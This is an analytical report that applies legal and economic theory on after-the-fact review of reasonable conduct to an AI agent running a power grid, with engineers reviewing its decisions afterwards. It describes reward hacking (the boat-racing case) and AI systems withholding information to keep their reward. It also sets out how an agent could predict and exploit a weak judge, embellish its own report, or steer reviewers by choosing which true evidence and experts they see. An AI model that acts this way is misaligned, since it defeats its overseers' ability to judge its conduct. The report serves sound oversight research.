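# After-the-fact review of reasonable conduct when the judge is less capable than the agent

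## What after-the-fact review of reasonable conduct asks of a judge

Many duties in law and business are not spelled out in advance. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, and distributors promise their "best efforts". Somebody decides afterwards, usually because something has gone wrong, whether the conduct was good enough. In this report, the judge is the person who makes that decision, whether in a court or an audit office, and the agent is the person, firm or AI system whose conduct the judge examines.

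After-the-fact review lets the agent respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw, but it requires the judge to work out later, from the outside, what a sensible agent would have done. This is hard even when the two are equally capable. It is harder when the agent understands the work better than the judge does, as a surgeon understands surgery better than a jury, and when the judge depends on experts or documents that the agent helped produce.

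Suppose a power company authorises an AI agent to take "reasonable steps" to keep a regional grid stable overnight. Shortly after 2 a.m., a transmission line starts to run hot. The agent shifts power onto two other lines and does not start a standby generator, which would have cost $1,000 to run until dawn. At 4 a.m. one of those two lines trips, cutting power to a factory, which loses $200,000 worth of production. A week later, three of the company's engineers meet to decide whether the agent took reasonable steps. They have the record, which is everything a judge can examine afterwards. Here it consists of the logs and the agent's own report of the night. The agent weighed thousands of measurements in a few seconds, and the engineers cannot redo that calculation even though they have days.

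### Rules, standards and what they cost

The company could have given its agent a rule, which has its content set before anyone acts, such as "run the standby generator whenever a line carries more than 90 per cent of its rated load". It chose a standard, which gets its content after the act. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow defined the distinction entirely by this difference in timing and treated a law's level of detail as a separate question. His encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) gives the example of a rule that lists the hazardous substances nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would ban the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide afterwards whether a substance was hazardous. Rules can also draw finer distinctions than standards, though people often assume the opposite. A tax code, for example,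 draws far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what a fair tax payment was.

Kaplow compares rules and standards by cost. Rules cost more to create because someone has to study the problem in advance, while standards cost more to use because every agent has to predict what they require and every judge has to work it out again. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, and a standard costs 10 to write and 5 to apply. Over *n* cases the rule costs 100 + *n* and the standard 10 + 5*n*, so the rule is cheaper from the 23rd case on. A "case" here is any occasion on which someone has to find out what the law requires, even if they comply and never meet a judge. Kaplow therefore favours rules for the waste fluids of dry cleaners, which thousands of small shops handle every day, and standards for substances that hardly anyone uses. Rules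 also tend to bring conduct closer to what the law requires, since agents who cannot predict a standard may take too much care or too little.

The figures are for a competent judge. If the judge cannot follow the subject and has to pay for experts, applying the standard might cost 10 instead of 5, and the totals would then meet at 10 cases. This is a shaky argument for using rules whenever judges are weak, because whoever writes the rule needs expertise too, and needs it before knowing which situations will arise. If that raises the cost of drafting to 400, the totals meet only after 43 cases. A power company can write rules for ordinary nights, but the nights that end in a review are mostly unusual ones that nobody thought to write a rule for.

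### Who picks the proxies

Economists would call the company's instruction an incomplete contract, an agreement that doesn't say what to do in every situation. They have traditionally explained the gaps in two ways. Foreseeing and drafting for everything costs too much, and some facts are not verifiable, meaning that nobody can prove them to a judge at a cost worth paying. A fact can be plain to both parties and still be unverifiable. The economist Oliver Hart gave one of his own books as an example. Anybody could read it and see how good it was, but neither he nor his publisher could have proved in court that it met some agreed standard of quality, so his royalties depended on sales.

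Even so, people who write contracts often use vague terms. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, found "reasonable" terms in 53 per cent of the 24,965 contracts in one database and "best efforts" terms in 17 per cent. Their explanation starts from the fact that a court never observes performance directly, even under a precise term. If a contract calls for a widget weighing ten pounds, the judge does not weigh the widget; she hears the seller's witness and the buyer's witness and decides which to believe. If the contract calls for a widget of "merchantable quality", she must first decide whether weight, colour or something else matters. Scott and Triantis use the word "proxies" for the observable facts that a judge relies on in place of the quality she cannot observe. The parties choose the proxy themselves when they sign a contract with a precise term,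 whereas a vague term leaves the choice to the court.

*Bloor v. Falstaff*, a case from the 1970s, shows a court making that choice. The Falstaff brewery had bought the distribution network of another brewer, Ballantine, and owed the seller 50 cents on every barrel of beer sold over the next six years. The royalty gave Falstaff a reason to sell less, so the contract also required its best efforts to keep sales high. When the seller sued, the trial judge had to decide what best efforts would have looked like. He used as his benchmark the sales of Rheingold and Schaefer, two other brewers of roughly similar size and location. The parties could have written that benchmark into the contract, but they saved themselves the work and had to litigate the question later.

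Neither the parties nor the court is ideally placed to choose a proxy. When they sign, the parties know their own business and both want a contract that works, but they do not know what will happen later. Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil, for example, tied the price of jet fuel to a published listing for crude oil, which was a sensible proxy until government regulation in the 1970s caused the listing to diverge from the market price. A court choosing at trial would have known about the divergence and could have chosen a proxy that accounted for it. But the court sees only what interested parties bring. As Scott and Triantis note, by then the litigants know most about which proxy would be best, and each of them wants a different one.

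Scott and Triantis object to sorting facts into verifiable and non-verifiable for the same reason. The sorting treats a trial as an investigation that either finds the truth or fails. But in an ordinary civil trial the parties supply the evidence at their own expense, and the judge only has to decide whose account is more probable. The parties can also change the terms of the trial in their contract, for instance by agreeing who bears the burden of proof. So how verifiable a fact is depends on the setting, and a court that often errs can still be worth having. Scott and Triantis give the example of a seller who can give a widget an ordinary finish or spend $200 more on a premium one, and who owes $400 in damages if the court finds that she skimped. If the court catches a skimping seller only 75 per cent of the time, her expected liability for skimping is $300. If it wrongly blames an honest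 seller less than 25 per cent of the time, her expected liability with the premium finish is below $100. The premium finish therefore reduces her expected liability by more than the $200 it costs, so she chooses it. That adds $200 to the joint value of the deal, while the whole trial costs $100.

The example works because the court, though it makes mistakes, is much more likely to condemn bad work than good. If the judge could not tell the two apart, the seller would face the same liability whatever she did, so she would save her $200. Scott and Triantis mostly have commercial courts in mind, where the evidence is noisy but a judge can usually understand what it is about. Their optimism applies less clearly to a judge who does not understand the evidence.

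### Three numbers in a negligence case

An exact statement of what "reasonable" might mean helps show what it is for a judge to be out of their depth. The best-known one comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), an appeal about a barge in New York harbour. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from its pier with five other barges and drifted onto a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near its bottom. The barge sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the bargee who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. The question was whether his employer had been careless.

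Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the injury if it does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if *B* is less than *P* times *L*. The court put no figures on these variables, but we can do so in the power grid example. Running the standby generator would have cost $1,000, which is *B*. If at two in the morning there was a 1 per cent chance of a $200,000 loss that the generator would have prevented, then *P* times *L* was $2,000, and a reasonable agent would have switched it on.

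The engineers can partly work out two of the three numbers. They can get *B* from fuel prices if they already know that a standby generator was the right precaution to price, which itself takes some skill. The factory's bill is some evidence of *L*, but it shows only one of the range of losses the agent faced at two o'clock. They have no similar evidence for *P*, but the answer still depends on it. The two sides of the inequality balance at a probability of 0.5 per cent, so if one expert puts the chance at 1 per cent and another at 0.4 per cent, they disagree about whether the agent was at fault, even though both figures just sound small to someone outside the field.

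Hand came to doubt the arithmetic. In the Second Circuit's *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), about a truck that skidded on a frozen road, he wrote that only the cost of care can ever be quantified, and often even that cannot. The possible injuries vary too widely, and statistics on probability would help but "they never are" available. He thought such formulas were useful, if at all, for showing which factor decides a case. In *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, the legal scholar Richard Wright finds the test in only eleven of Hand's opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and argues that Hand never applied it in any of them. On Wright's account, courts rarely mention the test and instead decide by standards of justice based on the rights and relationships of the people involved.

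Wright may well be right about what courts do, and *Carroll Towing* itself reads that way. After stating the formula, the Second Circuit judges considered the short January days, the wartime bustle and the constant shifting of barges in and out, and concluded that it was fair to require a bargee aboard during working hours. But even a judge who cares only about fairness between the parties needs some idea of how big the risk was. The Second Circuit judges could do without a figure for *P* because they could picture a crowded harbour and see that it was dangerous. Nobody can picture the stability of a grid at two in the morning that way, so the engineers still have to estimate the risk.

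### Skill, information and control of the record

A less capable judge can be at a disadvantage in three ways that people often confuse. She may lack skill. Even with every measurement the agent had, the engineers might be unable to say whether shifting the load was wise. She may lack information, such as the temperature of the line at 2:10 or what the neighbouring grid was doing. Or she may lack control of the record, because the agent decided what to log and wrote the report she is reading.

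Gillian Hadfield drew part of this division in a 1994 article that Scott and Triantis quote, where she separated the errors courts make in observing a fact from the errors they make in drawing a conclusion from it. Observing a fact depends on information, while drawing a conclusion from it takes skill. Control of the record is a separate problem, since a skilled judge with plenty of information can still go wrong if the party under review compiled it. *Carroll Towing* contains a small example. The bargee was the person best placed to explain his absence, and he made up a story. The court treated the fabrication as evidence that he had no excuse, an inference that required no knowledge of barges.

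Hindsight helps a judge mainly by filling in missing information. In the week after the blackout, the factory's meter readings come in, the neighbouring operator sends its data, and a technician finds out why the line tripped. But the judge still knows no more about power engineering than before, and can't recover readings the agent never stored or, if the agent didn't write them down, its reasons for leaving the generator off.

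Knowing the outcome also improves the estimate of *P* less than one might expect. Suppose the engineers first think 1 per cent and 0.4 per cent equally plausible. A blackout is two and a half times as likely under the higher figure, so if one happens, the odds move from even to 5 to 2 in favour of that figure, which is real evidence but far from decisive. They would have learned almost nothing from a quiet night, because its probability is 99 per cent under the higher figure and 99.6 per cent under the lower.

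Scott and Triantis point out that, in contracts generally, a court's hindsight helps when the uncertainty is resolved before the agent has to act, because the agent can then foresee which proxy the court will choose. When the agent has to commit itself earlier, what the court has learned since may hurt. The grid agent acted at two and the line tripped at four, so the engineers have to judge a decision made under uncertainty that no longer exists for them.

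### AI alignment as an incomplete contract

So far, the AI system in the example could just as well have been a human night-shift operator. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who wrote the 1994 article, gives a reason to expect the same problem with AI agents in general. It compares a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour in training. Designers want the score to match what people value, but it regularly fails to. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the same targets because this earned more points than finishing the race.

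On their account, such failures are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Designers cannot think of everything, and working out the details costs money. AI designers leave out goals that no known method can teach, much as contract drafters leave out facts that no court could verify. Sometimes a drafter deliberately leaves a gap, such as an instruction to take reasonable steps, because they expect a third party with better information to fill it later.

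Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its reward function concerns vases. A human mover working on the same terms would walk around it. She knows that courts and custom add implied terms to her contract, and that if she broke the vase, someone would make her pay for it or think less of her. She also knows when those terms change, for instance when the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients and nobody cares about a vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can also predict whether the surrounding community would condemn an action and, if so, count that against it.

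This idea is attractive for vases, because anyone can see that a vase is broken. It is less attractive for the grid, because an agent that learns to predict condemnation learns to avoid what its judges can recognise as wrong, and weak judges may miss much of what is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a related danger in more advanced systems, which might withhold information to keep their current reward if they expect people to rewrite it. They also distinguish formal authority, the right to impose a decision, from real authority, the capacity to do so in practice. The three engineers certainly have formal authority but may lack real authority. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need special legal institutions to settle what their instructions meant.

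## How a judge's mistakes change what the agent does

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to predict whether people would condemn an action. Firms and drivers already do this when they ask how a court would judge their conduct, and a good prediction has to include the court's mistakes. Even if a judge is too strict as often as she is too lenient, her mistakes generally don't cancel out in their effect on conduct.

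### Two opposite incentives

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the standard analysis. The agent in its model chooses *x*, the amount of risk it imposes on others. In the grid example, *x* could be how heavily the agent loads the two remaining lines. Risk brings the agent a private benefit *B*(*x*), such as the fuel it saves, and causes other people an average harm *L*(*x*). (In Hand's formula *B* was the cost of a precaution, whereas here it is what the agent gains by leaving precautions out.) Each further unit of risk benefits the agent less than the one before and harms others more. The best level for everyone overall, *x*\*, is where a tiny increase in risk would benefit the agent exactly as much as it would harm others. This means *B*′(*x*\*) = *L*′(*x*\*), where ′ marks the rate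 at which a quantity changes as *x* rises.

The judge sets a limit after the act. If *x* is above the limit, the agent is liable for all the harm, *L*(*x*), and otherwise it is liable for none. An agent that knew the limit would be *x*\* would choose *x*\*, because taking less risk would give up benefit without reducing its liability, and taking more would make it liable for all the harm.

Now suppose the agent does not know where the limit will fall. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that it falls below *x*, which is the probability that the agent has to pay. The agent then expects to gain

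*B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*).

Taking slightly more risk raises the benefit at the rate *B*′(*x*). It also makes the possible bill bigger, which costs the agent *F*(*x*)*L*′(*x*) because it pays only some of the time. And it makes the bill more likely, which costs *F*′(*x*)*L*(*x*). At *x*\* the marginal benefit *B*′ equals the marginal harm *L*′, so the agent's incentive to add risk there is

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*).

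The expression before the minus sign is the part of the extra harm that the agent expects not to pay for. If it has a 30 per cent chance of being liable, it disregards 70 per cent of any harm it adds. The expression after the minus sign is what the agent gains by being slightly more cautious, which lowers its chance of having to pay. This gain can be large because a liable agent also pays for harm that would have occurred even at *x*\*. The agent takes too much risk if the difference is positive and too little if it is negative.

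For example, let *B* = 4*x* − *x*² and *L* = *x*², both in thousands of dollars. Then *B*′ = 4 − 2*x* and *L*′ = 2*x*, which are equal at *x*\* = 1. Without review, the agent would go to 2, where its benefit peaks. Suppose the judge's limit is right on average and normally distributed around 1 with standard deviation *s*, so about two limits in three fall within *s* of the right answer. The chance of liability at 1 is then one half, and *F*′(1) is the height of the normal curve at its centre, about 0.4/*s*. Since *L*′(1) = 2 and *L*(1) = 1, the incentive is ½ × 2 − 0.4/*s*, or 1 − 0.4/*s*.

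If *s* is 0.2, the incentive is about −1 and the agent does best at *x* = 0.92, because lowering *x* slightly removes most of the risk of an adverse verdict. If *s* is 1, the incentive is about +0.6 and the agent does best at 1.13, because lowering *x* slightly hardly changes the verdict. The two effects cancel only when *s* is about 0.4. The judge is unbiased in all these cases, and whether the agent ends up at the right level depends on how widely her limits vary.

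The calculation assumes that the judge sees *x* correctly but errs about the limit. She might instead know the right limit and misread what the agent did. Calfee and Craswell point out that Peter Diamond had already modelled that kind of error, and that a change in *x* affects the chance of liability in the same way. The agent's incentives at the margin are therefore the same whether the three engineers are unsure how heavily one may load a line or how heavily the agent loaded it.

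### Paying for all the harm or only the added harm

Much of the overcaution comes from making the agent pay for harm that good conduct would not have prevented. Schwartz (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Legal Error*, describes how the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady criticized the assumption that agents must pay for such harm. In Kahan's example, someone who has to build a fence to protect passers-by from cricket balls builds it too low, and a ball flies over that would have cleared even the required fence. It seems odd to make the builder pay for the resulting injury, since a proper fence would not have prevented it.

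If the agent pays only for the harm it added by going over the limit, it pays almost nothing for a slight violation, and the term that rewards caution drops out of the formula. The incentive at *x*\* becomes [1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*), which is never negative. Calfee and Craswell also derive this result. In the numerical example with *s* at 0.2, this change makes the agent choose about 1.14 instead of 0.92, so it is now less cautious than it should be, when before it was too cautious.

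Schwartz suspects that courts hold defendants liable for only the added harm when they can easily separate it, and for all the harm when they cannot. Anyone can see whether a cricket ball would have cleared the fence, but it is much harder to tell whether a pedestrian hit by a speeding car would have escaped injury at the lawful speed. If Schwartz is right, judges who don't understand the subject will tend to hold agents liable for all the harm, because they lack the skill to work out what would have happened otherwise. Agents would then be overcautious, as long as the verdicts were not too erratic.

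Changing the size of the penalty can, in theory, correct either distortion. A traditional rule in the economics of punishment is to divide the penalty by the probability of incurring it. Here that means doubling the penalty, which works if the agent is penalized only for added harm. If it is penalized for all the harm and *s* is 0.2, the right multiplier is about two thirds, and doubling would make an overcautious agent even more cautious. But setting the multiplier requires knowing how the judge's errors are distributed, and a judge who cannot follow the agent's conduct is unlikely to know this about her own errors.

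Scott and Triantis's example of the widget seller did not show this overcaution because she had only two finishes to choose from, and the premium one was the best she could offer. Schwartz notes that in such yes-or-no models both kinds of mistake reduce compliance. Acquitting the guilty lowers the expected penalty for a violation, and condemning the innocent makes compliance less worthwhile.

### An agent that can predict the verdict

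So far, the agent knows how the judge's possible limits are distributed but not which one it will face. A much more capable agent might know that too, because a judge who decides by one or two simple signs, unable to follow the rest, is fairly easy to predict. Calfee and Craswell place a known limit at *x*\*, but their payment rule also gives the agent's best response when a known limit is too high or too low.

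Suppose the benefit and harm are the same as before, the agent again pays for all the harm if it exceeds the limit, and it knows the judge will tolerate risk up to 1.5. The agent takes a risk of exactly 1.5, because it pays nothing up to that level and going further would make it pay more than the extra benefit. The same holds for any limit between 1 and 2, so the agent's risk rises one for one with the judge's error. If the limit is above 2, the agent stops at 2 because it gains nothing from more risk.

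If the limit *z* is too strict, meaning below 1, an agent that obeys it keeps 4*z* − *z*². An agent that disobeys does best at *x* = 1, where it gains 3, pays 1 and keeps 2. The two choices are equally good at *z* = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The agent therefore obeys limits down to 0.59, becoming more overcautious as they tighten, but below that it returns to 1 and pays. If the judge charges only for the harm added by exceeding the limit, the agent ignores every limit that is too strict, stays at 1 and pays the difference. Kahan made the same point with a fence that every judge wrongly thinks should be eleven feet high instead of ten. The builder still builds ten feet, because the eleventh foot costs more than the liability it avoids. When limits are too lenient, however, the agent's conduct still shifts one for one with them.

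This makes the same errors worse when the agent can foresee them, at least in this model. Suppose again that the judge's limits scatter around 1 with *s* at 0.4 and that she charges for all the harm. An agent that cannot predict the individual verdict takes a risk of about 1, and society gets the full net benefit of 2. An agent that can predict each verdict before acting raises its risk to as much as 2 when the judge will be lenient, but lowers it to no less than 0.59 when she will be strict. Its average risk rises to about 1.09, and nearly a tenth of the net benefit is lost. With *s* at 1, the loss is about 0.03 for the agent that cannot predict and about 0.53 for the one that can.

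People already buy some of this foresight from lawyers. In *Probabilistic Compliance*, Raskolnikov (2017) argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, but also that people tend to take more compliant positions when the law is less uncertain. Better prediction therefore need not make conduct worse. In the model above, its effect depends on the errors being predicted, and an agent that can perfectly predict a judge who is always right behaves perfectly.

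### Courts that know nothing

According to Robert Scott, co-author of the article on contract design, the legal scholar Eric Posner's *A Theory of Contract Law under Conditions of Radical Judicial Error* (1999) assumes that courts are "radically incompetent" and asks which legal arrangements could still be justified. In *The Case for Formalism in Relational Contract*, Scott sets out the strategy this suggests, in which courts enforce the written terms literally and neither fill gaps nor make adjustments afterwards. The usual alternatives demand more of courts, which would have to work out what terms most parties would have wanted, or what outcome is fair now that circumstances have changed.

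A literal reading works for a rule but gives little guidance on a standard such as "take reasonable steps". So for the power company, the advice amounts to either writing rules or not relying on a court to enforce the instruction.

In the economic model, a court that cannot judge conduct may still be useful if it can measure harm. If verdicts were coin tosses, the agent in the numerical example would choose *x* = 1.33, which is too high but well below the 2 it would choose with no court at all. The threat of damages still has some effect on its choice because the damages grow with the harm, even though their likelihood does not depend on the agent's conduct. A judge who found against the agent every time would get it to choose 1. This is the idea behind strict liability, where the agent pays for harm however careful it was. Coin tosses would not change the widget seller's conduct, because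 its damages were a fixed $400.

Scott reaches Posner's conclusion from a milder premise, that courts are poorly equipped to fill gaps in contracts. On this view, businesses follow two sets of rules, a strict one for court and a flexible one that they enforce socially. Courts that try to enforce the flexible set may destroy the informality that makes it work. Parties can make an exception by saying in the contract that they want a court to look at the wider context. A company that writes "reasonable steps" appears to be doing this.

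Cohen (1998), in *Implied Terms and Interpretation in Contract Law*, concludes that courts should not uniformly use either literal reading or the alternative, since the choice depends on drafting costs, the likelihood of court error and the risk that one side will exploit the wording. A review in the online journal Jotwell lists two common replies to scholars who doubt courts' competence: arguing that efficiency is not the only value in reading contracts, and turning attention away from negotiated deals between firms. Neither reply shows that courts are competent. Cohen's point is more useful for the grid, because literal reading also has a drawback when the agent is the more capable party. An agent that understands the wording better than its author did can comply with every term and still do something the author would have hated.

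Posner later expressed similar scepticism about economic models themselves. *Economic Analysis of Contract Law After Three Decades* (2003) argues that simple models leave out things that matter, while complicated ones depend on quantities nobody can measure or require too much of courts. The same complaint applies to the model of legal error, which depends on *F*, a quantity nobody can measure. Schwartz found no evidence on how often courts make such errors or how the errors affect conduct. Craswell, who had helped build the model, answered Posner's essay in *In That Case, What Is the Question?* (2003). He agreed that economists often cannot say which legal rule is best overall, but thought it still useful to know, for example, that larger damages usually give people more reason to take precautions. It seems fair to treat the results here the same way. The figure of 0.4 should not be used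 to set policy, but it is useful to know that unbiased errors can push conduct either way and that an agent can exploit the errors it foresees.

### When uncertainty improves conduct

Calfee and Craswell assume that all agents have the same costs and benefits. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, drop that assumption and find that uncertainty can help. Their agents choose how much care to take, so a higher number now means less risk. Care costs some agents more than others, but the judge cannot see an individual's cost, so she holds everyone to the level that would be best for an agent with average costs.

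If everyone knows the required level of care, most agents choose exactly that level. Agents with low costs of care have no reason to do more, and many with high costs do more than they should. Only agents with very high costs don't comply, instead choosing the level that is best for them and paying for the accidents. When the standard is uncertain, taking more care than the expected standard still lowers the chance of liability somewhat, so agents with low costs do so, while those with high costs take less care. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call this the smoothing channel.

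In their numerical example, the expected accident cost is 1 divided by the amount of care, and the standard is 1. The table applies those assumptions to four agents. In the last column, the agents think the standard is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1.

| Cost of a unit of care | Best level of care | Care if the standard is known | Care if the standard is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
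| 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Uncertainty brings the first and third agents much closer to the right level and makes the other two slightly worse. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci find in a simulation that a little uncertainty raises the total cost of accidents and care, because agents take too much care in order to be safe. A moderate amount lowers the total almost to the ideal, and a large amount raises it above its level with no uncertainty. They say that little can be concluded in general about the net effect, which depends on how costs vary in the population.

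They also describe a projection channel, in which agents who do not know what counts as reasonable guess partly from their own situation. Someone who finds care easy tends to assume others do too, so they expect a demanding standard and take more care. People who find care hard tend to expect a lenient standard and take less. Both guesses may be wrong about the law, but they move each person towards the level of care that suits them.

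The smoothing channel could also matter for a single AI agent, since a precaution that takes little effort one night may take a lot on another. If the engineers apply one standard to every night, some doubt about where it lies could lead the agent to do more on the nights when precaution is easy. But both channels depend on the agent's uncertainty, and an agent that can predict the verdict will do just enough to pass, as it would under a known standard. A judge who wanted the benefits of uncertainty would have to stay unpredictable to an agent that may understand her habits better than she does.

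### Whether an AI agent would respond this way

These models assume that the agent cares about its own gains and pays when it loses. Even human defendants can't always pay, and Craswell mentions that many in contract cases are insolvent or close to it. In the numerical example with a known limit of 1, obeying gives the agent 3. If the most anyone can collect from it is *K*, going to *x* = 2 gives it 4 − *K*. It therefore ignores the limit whenever *K* is below 1, even though doing so causes harm of 4.

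An AI system generally owns nothing that a court could take. The power company pays the damages, so the incentives in the model apply to the company. It can pass them on to the system through instructions, operating limits or training on past verdicts, but the system responds only if these methods work. If the company wants caution but its system has learned to put continuous power to customers first, higher damages may change the company's plans without changing what the system does.

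The model assumes a self-interested agent, which cares about harm to others only because it may have to pay for it. An AI system that cared about the harm directly would choose *x* = 1 even if it knew the judge would tolerate 1.5, so its ability to predict her would be harmless. A system pursuing a goal that money and penalties do not affect might ignore the verdict altogether. Calfee and Craswell find that a risk-averse agent leans further towards overcaution than one that compares only averages.

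The agent in the model also has only one way to make liability less likely, which is to lower *x*. The grid agent has another, because it writes the report the engineers will read. An agent that cares only about the verdict will make the report look better if that takes fewer resources than running the generator.

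## How the reviewed party shapes the evidence

An agent that influences what the judge investigates and which experts she hears can often win approval as effectively with true statements as with a false report, which somebody may discover. The agent usually also produces much of the record itself.

### Choosing what to investigate

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent, so without evidence she acquits everybody. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses, but he must by law report the results in full.

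If the prosecutor ran a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30 defendants in every 100. He gets more convictions with a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the test works, so when it clears a defendant, she is certain that he is innocent and acquits. When it incriminates a defendant, the chance that he is guilty is 30 out of 60, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 defendants in 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

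Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, does not prevent this. It requires only that the judge's beliefs after the test average out to her belief before it, as they do here (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The judge convicts as readily at 50 per cent certainty as at 100, so the prosecutor gains nothing by making her more certain than 50 per cent. The test does not make her decisions more accurate. If she acquitted everybody, she would decide 70 cases in 100 correctly. With the test she still decides 70 correctly, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones.

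An agent under review can use the same method to get approvals rather than convictions. Suppose the power company's engineers are reviewing 100 of the grid agent's decisions. They think only 30 were reasonable, and they will approve any decision that has at least a 50% chance of having been reasonable. The agent suggests checking whether every line was within its rated load after it acted. All 30 reasonable decisions pass, but so do 30 of the other 70, which left no margin in case a line failed. The engineers approve all 60, even though every figure they looked at was true. Simulating a line failure would have separated the reasonable decisions from the rest, but the agent did not suggest it.

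The agent's gain depends on what the engineers believe at the start and how they turn that belief into a verdict. If they thought 70 of the 100 decisions were reasonable, they would approve all of them without evidence, and the agent would do best to suggest no investigation. If they thought only 30 were reasonable and insisted on being 90 per cent sure before approving a decision, the agent could get only about 33 approved, three of them unreasonable. If they started from the same belief but gave each decision a mark equal to the probability that it was reasonable, the agent would gain nothing, because the average mark would be 30 per cent whatever they investigated. Kamenica and Gentzkow's result requires a judge whose response is not simply proportional to her belief. Most reviews meet this condition because they end in a yes or a no.

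The model also favours the judge by assuming that she knows how often the test incriminates innocent people. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating, even one that let the prosecutor lie, would get him convictions in more than 60 per cent of cases, but this limit depends on her knowing that rate. If the engineers wrongly believed that the load check caught nearly all bad decisions, the agent could suggest a check that every decision passes and get all 100 approved, at least until the engineers noticed that nothing ever failed.

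The prosecutor in the model also controls what evidence exists. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that an unexpected witness could upset his plan, because *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 decision of the US Supreme Court, obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. In the grid case, the factory's meter readings and the neighbouring operator's data could have the same effect as that witness. Finally, the judge in the model, unlike a real judge, is guaranteed that what she hears is true. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) uses a version of the game for language models, in which the judge's instructions likewise state that the prosecutor may hold evidence back but that whatever he reveals is true.

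### Choosing who testifies

A party that cannot choose the investigation may still be able to choose the expert. Suppose experts' honest opinions are normally distributed around the truth, and a party consults several experts but calls only the one whose opinion it likes best. The table gives the average distance between that opinion and the truth. The last column applies this result to the grid, assuming the true chance of a blackout was 1 per cent and experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

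| Experts consulted | Average shift towards the party, in standard deviations | Average of the lowest estimate of blackout risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.89% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.77% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50% |

Leaving the generator off was reasonable only if the risk was below 0.5 per cent. An expert picked at random would have about a 1 in 160 chance of putting it that low. With 100 experts to choose from, the company would have a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one who did. That expert would be sincere, so cross-examining her about her honesty would not discredit her.

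The judge is misled because she does not know how many experts the company asked. If she knew, and also knew how widely experts differ, she could subtract the average shift. The corrected opinion would be more precise than one random opinion, because the most favourable of 100 opinions has a standard deviation of only 0.43, compared with 1 for a single opinion. A mildly favourable opinion from the best of 100 experts would be strong evidence against the company, since the other 99 must be less favourable.

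The table overstates the problem when experts share their errors. If half the variance in their opinions comes from something they have in common, such as the same textbook model, a search affects only the other half, and the shift for 100 experts falls from 2.51 to about 1.77 standard deviations. An opponent who also searches will cancel some of the shift. If one side consults 100 experts and the other consults five, the midpoint between the two witnesses is off by half the difference between 2.51 and 1.16, or about 0.67 standard deviations. These figures exclude any tendency of experts to favour whoever is paying them.

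A party can also pay for the research that experts rely on. *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008) concerned the punitive damages that Exxon owed for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. A blog post, *legal empirical studies for hire* (2008), summarises a *New York Times* column about the company's efforts to find an expert and a study that would take "a dim view" of such damages. In footnote 17 of the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced in *Exxon-tainted research?*, Justice David Souter listed four publications from studies that gave mock juries the same hypothetical case to see how predictable their awards were. He declined to rely on them because Exxon had paid for part of the research.

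Souter used the funding source as a proxy for the quality of the research. A judge can apply this proxy without understanding the statistics, but it excludes sound studies along with slanted ones, and it doesn't stop a party from picking the study it likes best from independent research. It may not have made much difference in this case either, since the Court still called punitive awards starkly unpredictable and cut the award against Exxon from $2.5 billion to about $507 million. According to the ABA Journal's *Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected*, critics said that Souter had disclaimed the studies and then adopted their approach.

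### Making, altering and withholding the record

In *Evidence Tampering*, Sanchirico (2004) uses the title phrase for everything parties do to change the evidence that events would naturally leave behind. They can add to it by forging documents or lying, and reduce it by destroying documents, never creating them or bribing witnesses to keep quiet. One of his examples is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which shredded trunkloads of audit papers after learning that the US securities regulator was looking into Enron.

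Scholars before Sanchirico thought the law on evidence tampering was too lenient and concentrated too much on tampering during a lawsuit or just before one, which encourages people to tamper earlier. Sanchirico replies that they treat a trial as a search for the truth about the past, when it is also part of how the law influences conduct and can serve that purpose even if it fails to find the truth.

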